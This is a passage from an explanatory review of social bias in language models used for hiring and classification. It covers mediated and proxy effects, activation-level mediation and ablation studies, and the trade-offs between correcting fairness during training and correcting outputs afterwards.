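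Alignment also changed how much the same qualifications helped different candidates. In the aligned models, an increase of one standard deviation in general skills added 0.19 to the log odds for a white man without a disability and 0.32 for a white woman without one. Black and disabled candidates also gained more. Alignment more than tripled the extra gain for women and Black candidates and more than doubled it for disabled candidates. Women and Black candidates also gained more from each year of work experience, but disabled candidates did not.

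This is moderation, because the stated attribute changes how much a qualification counts. The text can't mediate the effect, because Wang and colleagues drew the qualifications independently of the attributes and gave every résumé to all eight kinds of candidate. Women and men therefore had the same distribution of skills and experience.

The gaps between groups also changed when résumés lacked information. Résumés for candidates with no work experience had no work section, so they also left out the general skills it would have described. On these résumés, the aligned models' advantage for women fell from 0.14 to 0.10 in log odds, and their disability penalty grew from 0.07 to 0.12. The advantage for Black candidates also shrank, but not significantly. Wang and colleagues compare this to statistical discrimination, in which an employer who lacks information about a person falls back on beliefs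 about the group. A model might likewise estimate weaker skills for a disabled candidate when the résumé doesn't list any. This would be a direct effect that runs through an internal mediator, the model's estimate of the candidate. The experiment measured only decisions, so the estimate is a hypothesis, though Fuentes and Mueller's work on inferred competence makes it plausible.

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) used names instead of stated attributes to signal gender and ethnicity, and also found moderation. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 10,800 invented freelancers, whose attributes all varied independently, against 16 project descriptions. On average, gender and ethnicity made very little difference to the scores, but the model weighted signals of productivity differently for different groups, so an audit that compared only average scores could have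 found no bias.

Attribute-swap training could remove these effects if its pairs included skilled and unskilled candidates and résumés with missing sections. The content of real alignment data may partly explain the pattern. In OLMo 3's safety data, 4.6% of examples mentioned disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. Among examples that advocated equality for a group, those about disability were 34% rarer than those about gender and 40% rarer than those about race. This evidence is correlational and comes from one model family.

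The same study did not test mediated effects, but it found that aligned models put more weight on experience, which implies that any group with less experience loses more. In the matched pairs, one year less of work experience lowered a candidate's odds of selection by 9% in base models and by 33% in aligned ones. The aligned models' advantage for women offsets about four months of missing experience. A woman with one year less experience than an otherwise identical man would still have odds about 24% lower than his. Experience is usually relevant to a job, so the larger penalty may well be justified. But it shows how training can shift the direct effect in women's favour while strengthening an indirect effect against them through experience.

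### Proxy words in fine-tuned classifiers

Two older studies fine-tuned models for particular tasks and tested what happened to bias. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) used RoBERTa, a language model that developers commonly fine-tuned as a classifier, and trained it for two tasks. One was to identify which of 28 occupations a person had from their online biography, using a dataset of about 400,000 biographies. The other was to flag toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages.

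The researchers first tried to debias RoBERTa before fine-tuning it. Their method, which resembles directional ablation, subtracts each word representation's projection onto directions associated with a group. It reduced the model's association between pronouns and occupations, but the fine-tuned classifiers behaved much as they did without it. They were still 1.3 times as likely to correctly identify the occupation of surgeons who used "he" as of surgeons who used "she". Even when the researchers applied the method at fifty times the standard strength, the disparities across occupations correlated at 0.96 with the original ones.

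The pronouns cannot have caused the disparity directly, because the researchers had removed them from the biographies. The classifier must have responded to other words, whether proxies such as "mother" or real differences in how men and women described their work. The fine-tuning data explained far more of the disparity than the original model's bias did. The timing of an edit therefore matters. Karvonen and Marks edited a finished model's activations as it ran, so no later training could restore the association. Steed and colleagues edited RoBERTa before fine-tuning it, so it could relearn the association from the biographies.

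Steed and colleagues also tried deleting identity terms such as "gay" from the toxicity training data. This worked for a network that started from random weights, but in pretrained RoBERTa the disparities after deletion still correlated at 0.93 with the original ones. They speculate that RoBERTa had already learned from the web that such terms often appear in insults, so it did not need to see them during fine-tuning.

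Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, followed up with a more specific hypothesis. Pretraining teaches a model to predict hidden words from their neighbours, so it ties an identity term to the words that often appear near it, and those words can then stand in for the term. To find them, the researchers used pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

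The value is positive when two words occur together more often than expected by chance. In the biographies, "yoga" was associated with women and "software" with men. The researchers masked the identity terms and the words that scored above a threshold, then fine-tuned BERT, another pretrained model, on the masked text.

Deleting identity terms can fail to reduce bias, and proxies are one reason. On a toxic-comment test set built from templates, BERT wrongly flagged an average of 7.3% of harmless comments across identity groups. The rate was 7.7% after masking only the identity terms, but 1.8% after masking their proxies too. In occupation classification, masking identity terms alone reduced the typical gap between men and women in correct classifications from 14.5 points to 10.3. Masking proxies too reduced it to 8.8, with a small loss of accuracy. But masking 30% of words at random reduced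 it to 11.0, so some of the benefit may have come from hiding words of any kind.

Both studies used small models that are now long out of date, but newer models still respond to gendered words, sometimes without inferring anything about the person. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) gave nine models sentences such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and asked for the person's likely gender. Words associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%, although walking past a shop reveals nothing about the person. Across all the words, the shift was 73% as large as when the person had shopped there or otherwise engaged with the thing mentioned. The models were guessing gender, not making decisions, so the result doesn't show that applicants would be harmed. It does suggest that some proxy effects are loose associations between words rather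 than reasoned inferences about a candidate.

### Why equal treatment of names does not clear the mediators

The June 2026 audit by Gao and colleagues is the strongest evidence against the claim that current models generally discriminate against Black applicants or women because of their names. No model it tested from 2024 or later significantly favoured white names, and Claude 3 Haiku, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-oss-120b and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant racial gap. OpenAI's models favoured white names in 2023, favoured Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no significant gap in 2026. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested favoured women and the other two showed no gap.

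However, the audit cannot detect most mediated effects, because the two candidates in each pair differed only in name and had the same education, employment history, age and sex. It measures the same difference that attribute-swap training minimizes, so it misses the same effects. A model that rejected everyone from a particular college would show no racial gap in this test, but in practice it could still reject Black applicants at a higher rate if they were more likely than other applicants to have attended that college.

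The result is some evidence about proxies, because a model whose decisions don't depend on the race a name suggests is less likely to make decisions that depend on the race a college suggests. But the work on dialect shows that a model can describe a group favorably when the group is named and still rate its members harshly based on how they write. Many changed decisions can also offset one another and leave a gap near zero. Every model from 2024 or later gave the two candidates different answers in at least 547 of the 24,024 pairs, even though Gao and colleagues had set the models to answer deterministically.

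Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave five models 60 Japanese résumés under male and female names. Women scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, and removing the name eliminated nearly all of this advantage. The bias therefore came from the name in that experiment, where the men's and women's résumés were otherwise identical. Real applicants' work histories differ between the sexes, and those differences would remain after names were removed.

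To test for a mediated effect, a researcher has to change the mediator, as Veldanda and colleagues did when they added maternity leave to résumés.

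## Evidence from inside the model: what remains after outputs change

Changing the college or employment gap mentioned in a text can show that this detail affects a model's decision, but not how the network produces the effect. Suppose a résumé scorer treats a gap as a sign that the candidate is a mother, and fine-tuning then reduces the penalty. The training may have removed the link between gaps and motherhood, or it may only have stopped that link from affecting scores. Researchers with access to the model's activations can try to distinguish these cases.

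### Tracing an effect through a network

Vig and colleagues adapted mediation analysis to neural networks by treating a component of the model as the mediator. The component can be a neuron or an attention head, which controls how much the model draws on each earlier word. The input affects the component, and the component affects the output, just as sex affects an employment gap and the gap affects a score.

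The method needs four runs of the model. The first two make the comparison described earlier, in which replacing "nurse" with "man" raised y, the probability of "he" divided by that of "she", from 0.14 to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. During both runs the researcher saves z, the activation of the chosen component. The last two runs combine the prompt from one run with the activation from the other:

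indirect effect = y(nurse, z(man)) / y(nurse) − 1

direct effect = y(man, z(nurse)) / y(nurse) − 1

To measure the indirect effect, the researcher keeps "nurse" in the prompt but gives the component the activation it had after "man". If this change alone doubled y from 0.14 to 0.28, the indirect effect would be 1. To measure the direct effect, the researcher puts "man" in the prompt but gives the component the activation it had after "nurse", so any change in y must come through the rest of the network. These are Pearl's natural effects, expressed as proportional changes in y and averaged over many prompts.

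When a small version of GPT-2 had to link a pronoun to one of two workers in a sentence, changing 10 of its 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them. When Vig and colleagues changed neurons one at a time, the indirect effects added up to only 4.0, compared with 112.3 when they changed all the neurons together. An auditor who tested neurons one at a time would have missed more than 96% of the effect.

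The total effect is an imperfect measure of debiasing because it compares "nurse" with "man", and a competent model should predict "he" after "man". Suppose training left y at 0.14 after "nurse" but cut it from 13.1 to 1.4 after "man". The total effect would fall from about 93 to 9, even though the stereotype about nurses had not changed.

This complicates the results of *What Changed?* (Jeoung and Diesner, 2022), which applied the method to GPT-2 before and after debiasing. The total effect fell from 2.865 to 2.046 after further training on text with the gendered words swapped, and to 1.858 after training with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. But fine-tuning the original model to detect toxic comments, with no debiasing, cut the total effect to 0.122. Perhaps this training removed a stereotype by accident, but the model may simply have become worse at predicting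 pronouns.

The indirect effects were concentrated in the first two layers, which include the representations of individual words, and these layers also changed most in training. Other measures gave conflicting results on whether debiasing had worked. Swapping gendered words lowered GPT-2's score on CrowS-Pairs from 56.87 to 54.96, closer to the ideal of 50. Another test measures how closely the model associates men and women with careers and school subjects. In three of its six versions, the debiased model showed a significant association that the original model had not.

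### Expressed and encoded gender bias after fine-tuning

Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* by measuring outputs and activations on the same prompts. They tested three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, with openings such as "My friend is a nurse", which don't state a gender. The profession is a proxy from which the model may infer gender, much as a résumé scorer might infer motherhood from an employment gap.

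Each model wrote 60 continuations for each of 14 professions. A larger model labelled the person in each continuation as female, male or neutral. The expressed bias of a profession is:

(female − male) / all continuations

The score runs from −1, if every continuation describes a man, to 1, if every one describes a woman. The researchers summarized each model by its "polarization", the average distance between each profession's score and the mean for all professions, with a small rescaling. Subtracting the mean prevents a general tendency to write "he" from counting as a stereotype about particular jobs.

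They then fine-tuned each model to reduce gender bias, using more than 12,000 examples from five datasets. Llama's score for "electrician" went from −0.90 to −0.17, which means that in 60 continuations, men outnumbered women by 54 before fine-tuning and by about 10 afterward. Polarization for professions fell close to the level for topics that have little to do with gender, such as diseases and months, though the effect was weaker in Mistral. Scores on general tests of knowledge and instruction-following changed little.

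Bouchouchi and colleagues estimated a gender direction in the model's activations from pairs such as "woman" and "man", then measured how far each prompt lay along it. "Nurse" and "librarian" were on the female side, "electrician" and "programmer" on the male side. A wider spread of professions along this direction indicated stronger encoded bias. As a chance baseline, they measured the spread along 200 random directions. Fine-tuning narrowed the spread for professions in Llama, but it stayed above the baseline. Because encoded bias did fall, the paper's title is a little too strong.

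Fine-tuning also largely preserved the order of the professions. Llama's encoded scores after fine-tuning still had a strong rank correlation with the bias it had expressed before. Rank correlation ignores size, so it would have been the same even if fine-tuning had cut every profession's encoded score to a tenth of its original value.

A correlation also cannot show that the model uses the gender direction to generate text. Bouchouchi and colleagues tested this with directional ablation, which removes one direction from the activations. They also ran the ablation under an adversarial instruction that brought the bias back in the fine-tuned models.

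| Llama 3.1 8B | Polarization for professions | After ablating the gender direction |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| After fine-tuning, with the adversarial instruction | 0.39 | 0.11 |

This is good evidence that gendered writing depends on the gender direction, both before and after fine-tuning, but weaker evidence about the stereotypes themselves. The ablation acted at every layer and on every token, including any "he" or "she" the model had already written. Without that direction, a model might be unable to write consistently about a man or a woman, whatever it associated with nurses. Ablating the direction only at the word "nurse" would be a more specific test. The researchers ablated the direction in the fine-tuned model only under the adversarial instruction, so the result does not show that the remaining association affects the model's ordinary answers.

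Fine-tuning had different effects on two more realistic tasks. When Llama wrote short reading exercises about the same professions for people learning English, fine-tuning cut polarization from 0.28 to 0.08. When it wrote bedtime stories about those professions, fine-tuning did not reduce polarization. An ordinary request could therefore still produce biased stories, without any attack on the model.

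The likely reason is that fine-tuning mainly taught the model to avoid gender. Under the paper's score, 60 neutral continuations count as just as unbiased as 30 about women and 30 about men, so a model can do well by writing "they". That is more awkward in a story with a named hero than in a sentence about a friend. The paper's sample outputs fit this explanation. In a reading exercise, the fine-tuned model described a librarian as "a person" and then used "they", but its story about a nurse had a heroine called Emma.

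### When less encoding goes with more bias

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) report a case where a model that represented race less strongly seems to have been more biased, the opposite of what we would expect if encoded associations caused biased outputs. They compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B, which have the same pretraining. In explicit prompts, they asked how far the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In implicit prompts, they asked it to match the words itself.

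Alignment cut the share of biased answers to explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%. But on implicit prompts, the share of answers that linked "black" with weapons, guilt or negative words rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be unbiased. Sun and colleagues argue that this happens because the aligned model often fails to represent "black" and "white" as races when the context is ambiguous. If its training against racial bias takes effect only when it represents race, that training would not reduce bias on these prompts.

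They looked for this mechanism in the smaller Llama 3 8B. They took the activations for "black" and "white" from implicit prompts and inserted them into a question about whether a word referred to race or colour. Activations from the aligned model shifted the answer towards colour, while those from the base model shifted it slightly towards race. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the aligned model's activations pointed clearly to race.

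The researchers then tried to restore the missing representation by replacing the activations for "black" and "white" with ones taken from the phrase "Race: black and white". Biased associations fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that used the words in a racial sense cut the figure further, to 42.4%. Fine-tuning only the early layers also reduced explicit bias, from 61.1% to 11.5%.

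Replacing activations is the cleaner of the two experiments. In the other, many of the fine-tuning examples described racial disparities at work, so the model may have learned about discrimination as well as the meaning of two words. The 61.1% also fits the explanation poorly, because the aligned 8B model agreed with most of the explicit stereotypes before the intervention and so had little protection against racial bias for a representation of race to trigger.

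The larger doubt is whether the implicit prompts measured racial bias at all. English links the colour black with death and guilt, and a model that reads "black" as a colour may be repeating that convention. When Sun and colleagues made clear that the words meant colours, the 70B model gave almost the same result, 93.6%. When they used names, the figure was 38.5%, slightly against the stereotype. Sun and colleagues reply that an association counts as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That standard is reasonable for text that people will read, but an association that meets it is weak evidence of how the model would treat a Black applicant.

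Even so, the mechanism is possible in principle, and it matters for debiasing because a representation of a protected attribute can trigger a learned correction as well as feed a stereotype. In the résumé example, suppose a gap lowers the score by ten points for the missing experience. The model also represents the candidate as probably a mother, which triggers a correction that adds six points, so the net penalty is four. If a developer erases the representation of motherhood, the correction disappears and the penalty returns to ten.

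Erasing a model's representation of race or sex helps when the harm depends on that representation. This seems to have been the case in the college experiments, where removing a race direction from the activations shrank the gap between colleges. Erasure can backfire when the correction depends on the representation but the harm does not. A developer cannot determine which case applies by measuring how much information about race or sex the model contains.

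Alignment also seems to change a model's representations in some cases, not only how they are expressed. *Aligned but Blind* suggests that alignment changed how a model represents two ambiguous words. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studied seven biases in five model families, including sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Each bias had a direction in the activations that affected the outputs, and alignment had largely shaped those directions. None of the seven biases is a social bias, so the finding may not carry over to race or sex.

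### The same stereotype in different tasks

Bouchouchi and colleagues' stories show that the result of debiasing can depend on the task. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, tested this more widely, using about 45,000 prompts, seven recent models and nine kinds of bias, including caste and accent. In their opening example, a model refuses to choose whether a Brahmin (from a high-ranking Indian caste) or a Chamar (from a caste long treated as untouchable) should lead a temple committee. But it picks the Brahmin when asked to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone "pure and sacred".

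The main measure is the share of answered prompts in which the model made the stereotypical choice:

| Task | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Choose who gets a role or resource | 91.0% | 100.0% |
| Choose the more plausible of two sentences | 15.6% | 69.6% |
| Write a short comparison | 46.5% | 32.5% |
| Complete a sentence | 87.1% | 57.4% |
| Fill in a blank | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| Choose how a situation continues | 14.9% | 24.5% |
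| Assign two people to two jobs | 48.3% | 7.0% |

These numbers strongly support the claim that no single test can measure a model's bias, but not the paper's more specific claim that models counter stereotypes when a prompt is obviously about bias and reproduce them when it isn't. Kumar and colleagues class the first two tasks as explicit and the last four as implicit. By their averages, four of the seven models were more stereotypical on the explicit tasks, including GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 84.8% on those tasks and 47.1% on the implicit ones.

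Comparisons between tasks also need care. Because the measure leaves out refusals, a model that refused most prompts and gave stereotypical answers to the rest would score 100%. GPT-OSS-120B scored 100% on choosing who gets a role, but from only 136 answers. Kumar and colleagues treat 50% as neutral throughout, but the task about how a situation continues has three options, including a neutral one, so a low score may only mean that the model picked the neutral option. The job task includes an instruction to follow "common societal perceptions", so it tests whether the model has learned a stereotype more than whether it would act on one.

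A comparison within one task is more convincing. When filling in blanks, models refused 13.6% of prompts that asked them to match a race to a negative description, but only 3.4% of those with a positive description. For caste, the rates were 8.7% and 1.0%. We would expect this pattern if training had penalized insults to disadvantaged groups and ignored compliments to privileged ones. A hiring model could do a lot of damage by favouring one group of applicants, even without insulting the others, because it would leave fewer jobs for them.

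The word "redirected" describes a change, but Kumar and colleagues did not compare the models before and after alignment or examine their activations. Their results could mean that training suppressed a stereotype in some tasks but not in others, or that the models never had the same bias in every task.

### Encoded, used or idle

Arguments for worrying about encoded bias often rely on probes, small classifiers trained to predict some property from a model's activations. Vig and colleagues point out that probing shows only correlation. Activations can contain information that the model never uses, and it is hard to separate what the model has learned from what the probe has learned. A résumé scorer may need to represent a candidate's sex just to follow the pronouns in a reference letter, and a probe could detect that information even if it had no effect on the score.

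In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking five models to reason step by step reduced gender bias on questions whose correct answer was "unknown" because the text gave too little information. The results were mixed. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on BBQ rose from 43% to 76%, but Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on another benchmark, StereoSet, fell from 82% to 75%. The researchers then trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would choose the stereotypical answer, the opposite answer or "unknown". Most probes did well with or without step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers conclude that bias remained embedded in the model.

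A model has to represent its answer somewhere before giving it, so a probe should be able to predict that answer whether or not the model is biased. A successful probe therefore does not show that a separate stereotype survived the reasoning. The test would have been stronger if the researchers had removed what the probe detected and checked whether the answers changed.

Ablation provides causal evidence because it intervenes on the activations. If removing a direction changes a decision, something along that direction was contributing to it. This finding applies only to the task and prompts tested, and the edit may also remove something else the model needs. If the decision doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, since the model may carry the same information along other directions.

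Two experiments described earlier show that what a model encodes can be only loosely connected to its decisions. Steed and colleagues weakened the association in the underlying model, but their classifiers were still biased. Fuentes and Mueller studied models in which information about group could affect the decision, but this produced no measurable disparity.

Researchers can also use word associations to test for remaining bias without looking inside the model. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models to sort words between two groups, such as "wedding" and "office" between Julia and Ben. They also asked the models to make related decisions, such as which of the two should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. In GPT-4, the odds of a biased decision were 2.68 times as high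 when the word associations were completely stereotypical as when there was no association. That would raise a 50% probability to 73%.

This evidence that associations predict decisions is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt. Its sorted list was still in the text when it made the decision, so it may have matched the decision to the list. It also had little other information to base the decisions on. The bias was smaller when Bai and colleagues asked about one person at a time instead of a choice between two.

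The opposing evidence is more recent and closer to hiring. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models with Chilean surnames that signal social class. In the association test, the models divided 100 points between outcomes such as more and less prestigious universities. In the decision test, they scored profiles that were identical except for the surname for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid.

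| Model | Extra high-status points for elite surnames | Extra decision points for elite surnames |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.10 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.60 | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.80 | −1.37 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.00 | +0.15 |

In five of the eight models, the effect on decisions was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The correlation between association and decision across models was 0.201 and not significant (p = 0.633), but with only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Gemini linked elite surnames very strongly with high status, yet the surnames did not affect its decisions when it had relevant evidence about the candidate.

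The two studies differ in too many ways to contradict each other directly. Bai and colleagues forced older models to choose between two people and gave them almost no relevant information, whereas Abdullah X asked newer models to score one profile at a time. An association probably affects decisions more when the model has less other information, which would fit the larger disability penalty on résumés without a work section. Models may also respond differently to surnames that signal class than to race or sex. But a developer cannot treat an association test score as proof that a model's decisions are biased or fair.

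How much an idle association matters depends on what the model is used for. If an employer uses a model only to score résumés, with a fixed prompt and a numeric output, controlling that output may be enough. The employer can test the model on thousands of résumés and doesn't need to know how it would behave on other tasks. But users will give a general assistant tasks that nobody tested, and an association that is idle in one task can affect another.

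Even a narrow scorer needs tests that vary the mediators. If those tests reveal a penalty, an internal test can help explain it. A researcher could add an employment gap to a résumé while holding the model's activation along a motherhood direction at the value it had without the gap. If the penalty for the employment gap fell from ten points to seven, three points would have passed through the inference that the candidate was a mother. The other seven would remain even if fine-tuning removed that inference completely.

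## Correcting during training and correcting outputs afterwards

An employer who cannot fine-tune a résumé scorer can still adjust the scores it produces. In the running example, women average 60 and men 68, so adding eight points to every woman's score makes the averages equal. Women then score 74 without an employment gap and 64 with one, and men score 70 and 60. Parity training that stayed close to the old scores gave women 70 and 60 and men 66 and 56. These scores are all four points lower, so the two methods rank candidates identically and lead to the same decisions if the pass mark is also four points lower after parity training. Both methods leave the penalty for a gap at ten points and offset it with a four-point advantage for women.

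Attribute-swap training also has a counterpart that corrects outputs afterwards. The employer can score every résumé twice, once as a woman's and once as a man's, and use the average, which is 68 − 10m. Swap training without labels gives 70 − 10m, which is two points higher for everyone, but a gap lowers the score by ten points under both methods. Which effects survive therefore depends more on the criterion than on whether the developer enforces it during training or afterwards.

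The stage does matter in one respect, because training can reduce the penalty for gaps in work history and standard post-processing cannot target it. Standard post-processing uses only a candidate's score and group, so it must treat two women who score 56 alike, even if one has that score because of a gap and the other because of weak references. Training on the parity loss alone shrank the penalty for gaps by about a quarter, and parity training with sex hidden removed it.

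### Group pass marks for equalized odds

Equal averages take no account of whether candidates can do the job. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* proposed a criterion that does, called equalized odds, and a post-processing method for meeting it. Let Q = 1 for a candidate who would do the job well and Q = 0 for one who would not. A screening decision satisfies equalized odds if

P(pass | A = 1, Q = q) = P(pass | A = 0, Q = q)

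for both values of q. Suitable women must pass as often as suitable men, so the true positive rates are equal. Unsuitable women must also pass as often as unsuitable men, so the false positive rates are equal. A weaker criterion from the same paper, equal opportunity, applies only to suitable candidates.

To use the method, the employer needs records of past candidates' sex, score and later performance. Suppose the records cover 100 men and 100 women, with gaps as common as before. Regardless of sex, 90% of the candidates without a gap turned out to be suitable, compared with 40% of those with one.

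| | Men, no gap | Men, gap | Women, no gap | Women, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 80 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Suitable candidates | 72 | 8 | 36 | 24 |
| Chance of passing, one pass mark of 65 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Chance of passing, equalized odds | 77% | 0% | 100% | 23% |

With a single pass mark of 65, 90% of suitable men pass but only 60% of suitable women. Among unsuitable candidates, 40% of men and 10% of women pass. The employer then works out which combinations of true and false positive rates each group could reach with other pass marks. Giving each group its own fixed mark can't usefully match the two groups' rates, because each group has only two possible scores. The method therefore lets the employer choose at random which of two pass marks each member of a group faces.

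The employer then picks the pair of rates with the smallest expected loss among those that both groups can reach. If passing an unsuitable candidate is twice as bad as missing a suitable one, the employer passes 69% of suitable candidates and 31% of unsuitable ones. Men without a gap now pass 77% of the time, and women with a gap pass 23% of the time.

At the old pass mark, two candidates with the same work history got the same decision whatever their sex. The correction makes a woman's chance of passing 23 percentage points higher than that of a man with the same history, which creates a direct effect of sex. A gap still lowers anyone's chance by 77 points, down from 100, and the reduction comes entirely from the lottery. Women pass less often overall, at 54% against 62% for men, because fewer of the women in these records were suitable. The employer's loss rises from 56 units to 80, where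 one unit is the loss from missing a suitable candidate.

Scores that take many values make it easier to find matching pass marks, and equal opportunity needs no lottery if scores are continuous. The correction can still cost a lender much of its profit. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* applied the method to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, for a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default. With one pass mark for everyone, the lender kept 99.3% of the maximum profit. It kept 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% when each racial group had to qualify at the same rate. Equalized odds reduces profit because the lender must classify every group as poorly as the group whose scores are least informative.

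### Putting the criterion into the loss

In-processing can enforce the same criteria. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) train a classifier h to

minimize err(h) subject to |P(h = 1 | A = a) − P(h = 1)| ≤ ε for every group a.

Here err(h) is the error rate, h = 1 means the candidate passes, and ε is the difference the developer will tolerate. This version requires nearly equal pass rates. For equalized odds, the developer imposes the constraint separately on suitable and unsuitable candidates.

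The training alternates between two steps. One raises a multiplier, λ, on any constraint that the current classifier violates. The other retrains the classifier with penalties based on the multipliers, so that passing someone from a favoured group carries a larger penalty. The steps repeat until neither can make much further improvement, and the final classifier is a random mixture of the ones trained along the way.

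This is close to post-processing, because the adjusted costs produce separate pass marks for men and women. With equal numbers of women and men, the multipliers add δ to the cost of passing a man and subtract δ from the cost of passing a woman. Suppose the classifier estimates that a man is suitable with probability p. Passing him has an expected cost of (1 − p) + δ, and failing him has an expected cost of p, so he passes if p is above (1 + δ)/2. With δ = 0.1, men need a probability above 55% and women need one above 45%.

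If the classifier cannot use sex, it has to average the surcharge over everyone with the same features. In the example, three-quarters of the applicants with a gap are women, so passing any applicant with a gap carries an average discount of 0.05, and the probability they need falls to 47.5%, for men as well as women. Only a third of applicants without a gap are women, so those applicants need a probability of 51.7%.

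Of the versions of parity training considered here, only this one reliably pushes against the mediated effect. It does so because gaps are a proxy for sex, and it requires no judgement that the penalty is unfair. It would treat a missing forklift licence the same way if fewer women than men held one.

### Two causal structures with the same data

Equalized odds depends only on groups, decisions and outcomes, which can have the same joint distribution under different causal structures. The proof constructs two such structures, one running through a proxy and the other through a mediator, so equalized odds cannot be used to distinguish these two cases.

 

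In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, two groups repay loans at rates of 88% and 12%. We can code the groups as A = +1 and A = −1.

In the profiling structure, group membership affects repayment by a route the lender does not observe. The lender knows the language each applicant speaks at home, which reveals their group exactly. It also has a record of their financial activity, which is related to group only through repayment. The most accurate score adds the two together, so an applicant's group raises or lowers their score.

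In the income structure, group affects income, and income alone determines the chance of repayment. The most accurate score is simply income.

| | Profiling structure | Income structure |
|---|---|---|
| How group is related to repayment | By an unobserved route, with language revealing the group | Through income |
| Most accurate score | Financial activity + A | Income |
| Score that satisfies equalized odds | Financial activity | Income − A |

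The paper chooses the distributions so that groups, outcomes and scores match exactly across the two structures. In both, the most accurate score averages 2 for people in the first group who repay and 0 for those who default. In the second group, the averages are 0 and −2. Both scores therefore violate equalized odds equally, and the correction is the same for both: subtract one point from the first group and add one to the second. This removes the use of language as a proxy in the profiling structure, but in the income structure it gives people with the same income different scores because of their group.

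Any other criterion computed from the same three variables has the same limitation, whether a developer applies it during training or afterwards. Seeing the features does not help unless someone knows what they mean, because in this construction income equals language plus financial activity. The proof rules out a general method for separating fair routes from unfair ones using group statistics alone. It does not show that every real dataset is this ambiguous, because it needs only one matching pair of structures.

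A researcher can learn more about a language model by editing the home language or the income in an application and checking whether the score changes. These edits cannot show whether income determines repayment, because that is a fact about borrowers rather than the model.

Recorded outcomes can also be misleading. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) describes a hospital that uses the cost of past care as a stand-in for medical need. If a minority group has had less access to care, its selected patients can be sicker than the majority's even when the predictions satisfy equalized odds.

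The same could happen with employment gaps. Suppose managers had rated everyone with a gap as unsuitable and everyone else as suitable. A scorer that rejected only the candidates with gaps would match those ratings perfectly and satisfy equalized odds, while passing 80% of men and 40% of women. The entire mediated effect would remain, and an audit based on the ratings would find no errors.

### The dispute over which stage is better

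The case for correcting outputs afterwards rests partly on a theorem in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. If a score is the best possible estimate of each person's chance of a good outcome, then a suitable pass mark for each group, with some decisions randomized where necessary, satisfies equalized odds and performs at least as well as any other classifier that does. Retraining cannot improve on this because the score already contains all the information the features give about the outcome. A nearly optimal score gives nearly optimal results.

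Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues show in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) how badly the approach can fail without such a score. In a version of their example, sex predicts suitability correctly 95% of the time, while a skills test is correct 90% of the time and works equally well for women and men. A classifier trained only to minimize mistakes uses sex and ignores the test. Post-processing then has only sex to work with, so it must treat everyone alike to satisfy equalized odds, and it is wrong half the time. A classifier that used the test alone would satisfy equalized odds and be wrong 10% of the time.

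The correction fails because the model has already discarded information by answering only yes or no. If it had given probabilities, it would have given members of the sex with better prospects a 99% chance of being suitable if they passed the test and 68% if they failed, and members of the other sex 32% and 1%. Pass marks of 80% for the first group and 20% for the second would then have reproduced the test's decisions exactly. Woodworth and colleagues also construct cases in which probabilities are not enough, because a model with limited capacity leaves the test out of its estimate and post-processing again does no better than chance. They recommend imposing an approximate constraint during training, then using fresh data to correct the bias that remains.

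Early experiments slightly favoured correcting during training. Agarwal and colleagues compared the two approaches on four datasets covering income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations. Post-processing the outputs removed nearly all of the measured disparity, but it sometimes produced more errors than their training method did at a similar level of disparity.

In a much larger comparison, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained about 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from the US census, and came to the opposite conclusion. They argue that earlier comparisons were distorted because researchers often required exact equality from post-processing while allowing other methods some inequality, and because they compared methods built on models of different quality.

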